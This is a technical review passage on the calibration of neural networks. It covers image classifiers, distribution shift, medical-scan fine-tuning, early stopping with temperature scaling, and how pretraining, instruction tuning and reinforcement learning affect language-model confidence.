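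The local-optimality argument predicts the first regularity if gradient descent finds any rescaling of the logits that would lower the training loss. *What You See is What You Get* (2022) offers some theory for the second. It proves, for two classes, that if a network behaves alike on training and new data in a strong enough sense, its calibration errors on the two are also similar.

Carrell and colleagues tested the idea by training networks to tell cars from trucks, using a collection of five million generated images that resemble CIFAR-10. In one condition, a network made 100 passes over the same 10,000 images. In the other, it saw a million different images once each.

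The network that reused its images was well calibrated at first, with an ECE below 0.05 while its test error was still above 20%. After about 1,000 training steps, its test error kept falling but its test ECE rose. By the end, it put almost all its predictions in the highest confidence bin. Its training ECE was then near zero, and its test ECE was close to its test error. The network that always received new images kept a low test ECE throughout.

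The 2017 results are consistent with this account. The ResNet with the rising test loss had a test error of about 27%, so its ECE of 0.127 was well within the limit. Small datasets still cause the same problem. In *Calibration in One Go*, Kalampalikis, Olmos and Valera (2026) trained 101-layer ResNets from scratch on CIFAR-100, and the plain network again needed its calibration corrected.

Other results fit this account less well. Minderer and colleagues compared convolutional networks pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million or 300 million images. More data made the networks more accurate but left their calibration unchanged. After temperature scaling, the ECE of the smallest network was 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185. When they varied the number of training steps instead, longer training made the networks more accurate but worse calibrated. However, all of these networks then had a final round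 of training on ImageNet, which was the same for all three dataset sizes. A network can lose its calibration in that round, so this evidence against the account is weaker than it seems.

The underconfidence that Hekler and colleagues found is harder to explain by a gap between training and new data. A network is usually at least as accurate on its training examples as on new ones, so such a gap should make it overconfident rather than underconfident on new data. ConvNeXt's error therefore probably comes from the other term, which means that training never calibrated the network for the ordinary labels.

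Regularisation, the collective name for methods that discourage overfitting, could cause this underconfidence. Guo and colleagues had already found that more weight decay lowers confidence. Label smoothing moves the minimum of the loss towards lower confidence. With the common strength of 0.1 and 1,000 classes, the best output for the labelled class of an unmistakable photograph is only 0.9. A network with an accuracy of 86.2% that was perfectly calibrated for these smoothed labels would have an average confidence of about 77.6% and an ECE of 0.086. ConvNeXt's ECE of 0.094 is close to that, but this could be a coincidence, since strong distortion of the training images might also make a network underconfident on clean ones.

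Minderer and colleagues trained the same network on ImageNet with different strengths of label smoothing. Before temperature scaling, some smoothing gave the lowest ECE. After temperature scaling, the network trained without smoothing was best on clean images and at every level of corruption. They recommend training without smoothing and correcting the confidence afterwards. Hekler and colleagues name architecture, pretraining data and regularisation as possible causes of the underconfidence, but they don't determine which is responsible because separating them would require retraining many large models. For now, the number of passes explains overconfidence well, and regularisation is the most plausible cause of underconfidence.

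### Changed images and medical scans

A deployed network often receives inputs that differ from its training data. Its accuracy on these inputs usually falls more than its confidence does, so a network that was well calibrated becomes overconfident.

Hekler and colleagues measured this on 95 corrupted versions of the ImageNet test images, covering 19 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. As severity increased, ECE rose for the older models, as earlier studies had found, but fell for the newer ones, even though their error rate rose. The newer models were underconfident to begin with, and the usual drift towards overconfidence offset part of that.

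The same happened on ImageNet-V2, a fresh collection of photographs gathered in the same way as the original test set. The newer models' ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037, while the older models' ECE rose by 0.016 to 0.051. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because an earlier network misclassified them, the newer models' ECE barely changed and the older models' ECE rose sharply.

When ECE falls like this, it is partly because two errors with opposite signs happen to offset each other. Minderer and colleagues described the effect in 2021 in an underconfident family of networks, the only one in their comparison trained with label smoothing. After temperature scaling removed the underconfidence, that family's ECE rose with corruption, as the other families' did.

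Temperature scaling can make calibration worse under these conditions. Suppose a network has a confidence of 0.77 on clean photographs but is right 86% of the time, and a temperature below 1 raises its confidence to 0.86. On blurred photographs it is right only 77% of the time. If its confidence before scaling is still about 0.77 on these, that confidence is correct, and the scaled confidence is about 0.09 too high.

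Hekler and colleagues found this pattern in EVA. Temperature scaling fitted on clean images raised its ECE by 0.018 at the fourth level of corruption and by 0.034 at the fifth. The more flexible corrections also worsened its calibration at those levels, and every method worsened it on ImageNet-V2. For ConvNeXt, the corrections improved calibration on ImageNet-V2 but worsened it on ImageNet-A. The overconfident ResNet and the Vision Transformer improved on both datasets, since a $T$ above 1 lowers confidence, as changed images require.

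These results don't show how a network behaves far from its training data. Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025), in *Calibrated and uncertain?*, tested six methods that estimate class probabilities and their uncertainty, four of them based on neural networks. On three artificial datasets, all six were reasonably calibrated for inputs like the training data, but none of the four neural methods consistently became more uncertain for inputs unlike anything in it.

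Hekler and colleagues then fine-tuned ImageNet models on four medical collections, which are far smaller than the datasets of most calibration research:

| Images | Number | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Breast ultrasound | 780 | benign or malignant |
| Chest X-rays of children | 5,586 | pneumonia or not |
| Skin lesions | 10,015 | seven types of lesion |
| Retinal scans | 109,309 | four classes |

The networks ranked differently than they had on ImageNet. The two convolutional networks, ResNet and ConvNeXt, were more accurate and better calibrated than the two transformers on all four datasets. Hekler and colleagues suggest that convolutions suit standardised scans because they pick out local patterns. Temperature scaling helped about as much on the skin lesions as on ordinary photographs, but less on the other three datasets. It was also more reliable than the flexible corrections that had worked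 best on ImageNet.

Corrupting the skin images raised ECE along with the error rate for every architecture, including ConvNeXt. The newer models' falling ECE on corrupted ImageNet photographs therefore seems to come from training on huge numbers of similar images, so a clinic with a few thousand scans is unlikely to see the same effect. The breast result is less certain, because its test set was drawn from 780 images, and sampling noise can inflate ECE considerably in a set that small.

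### Stopping for refinement, then calibrating

Developers who train on limited data often stop when the loss on held-out data is lowest. In *Rethinking Early Stopping*, Berta and colleagues show that this is a poor time to stop if the network will be recalibrated anyway. The held-out loss includes calibration error, which recalibration would remove, as well as refinement error. When they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the two errors were lowest at different epochs, and the total was lowest at an epoch that was best for neither.

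Suppose that at epoch 40 the calibration error is 0.02 and the refinement error is 0.30, and at epoch 80 they are 0.06 and 0.27. The total loss is 0.32 at epoch 40 and 0.33 at epoch 80, so ordinary early stopping keeps the earlier network. Temperature scaling could at best lower the loss to 0.30 for the earlier network and 0.27 for the later one.

To fix this, they fit a temperature on the held-out data after every epoch and keep the network with the lowest loss after that correction. The corrected loss estimates the refinement error. The fit has to be fast to be practical, so they find the temperature by repeatedly halving an interval around the point where the derivative of the loss is zero.

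The paper explains the separation with a two-class example in which each class is a Gaussian cloud and the network is a logistic regression. Two numbers describe the fitted weights. One is their length, which sets the confidence, and the other, $a$, measures how well their direction matches the ideal one and determines the error rate. The model is calibrated exactly when the length, suitably measured, equals $a$. If $a$ is 2 and the length is 4, every logit is twice as large as it should be, and dividing the logits by a temperature of 2 removes all the calibration error. Training does not necessarily bring the length and the direction to their best values at the same time.

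Berta and colleagues trained two kinds of convolutional network on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, ten times each, for 300 epochs. Temperature scaling after ordinary early stopping lowered the test loss substantially, and choosing the epoch by the held-out loss after temperature scaling lowered it further. Choosing the epoch by accuracy, as Soudry and colleagues had advised, gave less consistent gains. Berta and colleagues also tested boosted trees and two fully connected networks on 196 tabular datasets. On the 65 with at least 10,000 examples, choosing by the loss after temperature scaling helped in most cases, while choosing by accuracy often gave a poor loss. Results were noisier on small or easy datasets, partly because a small held-out set is easy to overfit.

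The theory predicts a 2% lower loss for one example of regularised logistic regression, and up to 25% lower in settings where the calibration and refinement minima lie far apart. It also predicts that calibration error reaches its minimum before refinement error when most features are about equally informative, which matches what happens with images. Refinement error can reach its minimum first when there are a few good features among many useless ones.

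A lower refinement error reduces the loss and also brings the recalibrated outputs closer, on average, to the true probabilities of individual inputs. This is because the irreducible loss is fixed, so a lower refinement error means a lower grouping loss.

Good calibration may not require held-out data. Kalampalikis and colleagues trained the last layer with a smaller step size than the rest of the network, using the same cross-entropy loss and the same training examples. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, this generally matched or beat temperature scaling fitted on separate data. Slowing the last layer may keep the logits from growing so fast, but their experiments did not measure this.

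### Language models after pretraining

Language models come closest to the conditions that, in theory, favour calibration. In pretraining, they learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous collection of text, with cross-entropy loss and typically training on most of the data only once.

Researchers can check a language model's calibration on multiple-choice questions by taking its probabilities for the letters A to D as its confidence. OpenAI's published results show that GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining and clearly less so after reinforcement learning. Recent papers describe this as the general rule. According to the evidence summarised in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), models are generally well calibrated at next-token prediction after pretraining, and later training significantly damages their calibration.

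Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a short argument for why cross-entropy should have this effect. Collect all the texts to which the model gives more than a certain probability, and call this set $A$. Let $p(A)$ be the total probability that the model gives to the set and $\eta(A)$ the share of real texts that fall in it. Now multiply the probability of every text in $A$ by a factor $s$ and rescale so that everything again sums to one. The expected loss changes by

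$$\log\big(1 - p(A) + s\,p(A)\big) - \eta(A)\log s$$

At $s = 1$ the derivative of this expression is $p(A) - \eta(A)$. If the two differ, some small change in $s$ lowers the loss, so the model is not at a minimum. For example, if the model gives the set a probability of 0.6 but only half of real texts fall in it, setting $s$ to two thirds lowers the loss by 0.02. So if a model can make this kind of adjustment and has trained until no small change lowers the loss, $p(A)$ must be close to $\eta(A)$.

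This is the same local-optimality argument applied to a single threshold, and Kalai and colleagues point out that the result is weaker than a low ECE. A model that has learned nothing about language and gives every text the same probability passes the test perfectly. The test also concerns whole texts, so a model could pass it and still give the wrong probabilities for the answers to a particular question.

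Kalai and colleagues prove that a pretrained model that passes this test must produce some falsehoods, even if its training text contains none. Birthdays, for example, follow no pattern. If a fifth of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, they expect the pretrained model to be wrong about at least a fifth of such facts. A model could avoid all errors only by being miscalibrated, for instance by answering "I don't know" far more often than its training text does. A model that is well calibrated after pretraining can therefore still make many confident-sounding errors, since a sampled date looks equally definite whether its probability was 0.9 or 0.01.

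### What later training does to language models

After pretraining, developers fine-tune a model to follow instructions. Many then use reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of answers that earn a high reward. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that both stages hurt calibration even when accuracy improves, and argues that this happens because developers optimise accuracy and rarely measure calibration.

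The mathematics of the reward gives a more specific reason. Suppose a model earns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If $\eta_i$ is the chance that answer $i$ is right, given everything the model can tell about the question, and $p_i$ is the probability with which the model gives that answer, the expected reward is

$$\sum_i \eta_i\, p_i$$

If three answers have a 70%, 20% and 10% chance of being correct, a model that gives them in those proportions gets an average reward of 0.54, while one that always gives the first answer gets 0.70. The average reward is linear in $p$, so it is highest when the model gives the most likely answer a probability of 1. Absolute error, which weather forecasters learned to avoid, also favours a probability of 1 for the most likely answer. This kind of reward is not a proper loss, and the better the optimisation works, the further it moves the probabilities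 from the posterior.

Measurements in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) agree. It tested models on mathematical reasoning before and after reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether the final answer is correct. Before this training, every model had an ECE above 0.3, mostly from overconfidence. The training raised their confidence and made the overconfidence worse. Nakkiran and colleagues found underconfidence on problems that were easy for their models, which left little room for overconfidence. A model's confidence can't exceed its accuracy by 0.3 if it is right more than about 70% of the time, because confidence can't exceed 1.

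A reward for good calibration can solve this only if the model already gives some well-calibrated answers, because reinforcement learning can't strengthen outputs that the model never produces. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) sampled several outputs for each question and found that the probability of the final decision was high in almost all of them. This left no well-calibrated answers to reinforce, so the paper proposes a different training algorithm.

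The conversational format adds to the problem. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* reports that instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when the user supplies it. A posterior for the answer given the question would not depend on who wrote the answer. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* notes that the confidence tuned models state in words is often better calibrated than their token probabilities. The softmax output may therefore no longer be the best source of a probability.

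Tests also encourage guessing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know", so guessing is the better choice at any level of confidence. They propose stating a confidence target $t$ in each question and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. With $t = 0.9$, a wrong answer loses 9 points, and answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right exceeds 90%.

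It is harder to say how common severe miscalibration is among tuned models, because researchers tend to study badly calibrated ones. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026), for example, studies four open models with about seven or eight billion weights, chosen because they had gone through preference training and were notably poorly calibrated.

Later training need not have this effect. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned 12 models on artificial examples of random draws from known distributions. The models got better at producing outputs in the requested proportions, even for distributions they had not trained on. This skill differs from estimating how likely one's own answer is to be right, but the result shows that fine-tuning can bring output frequencies closer to a known target when the training rewards the match.
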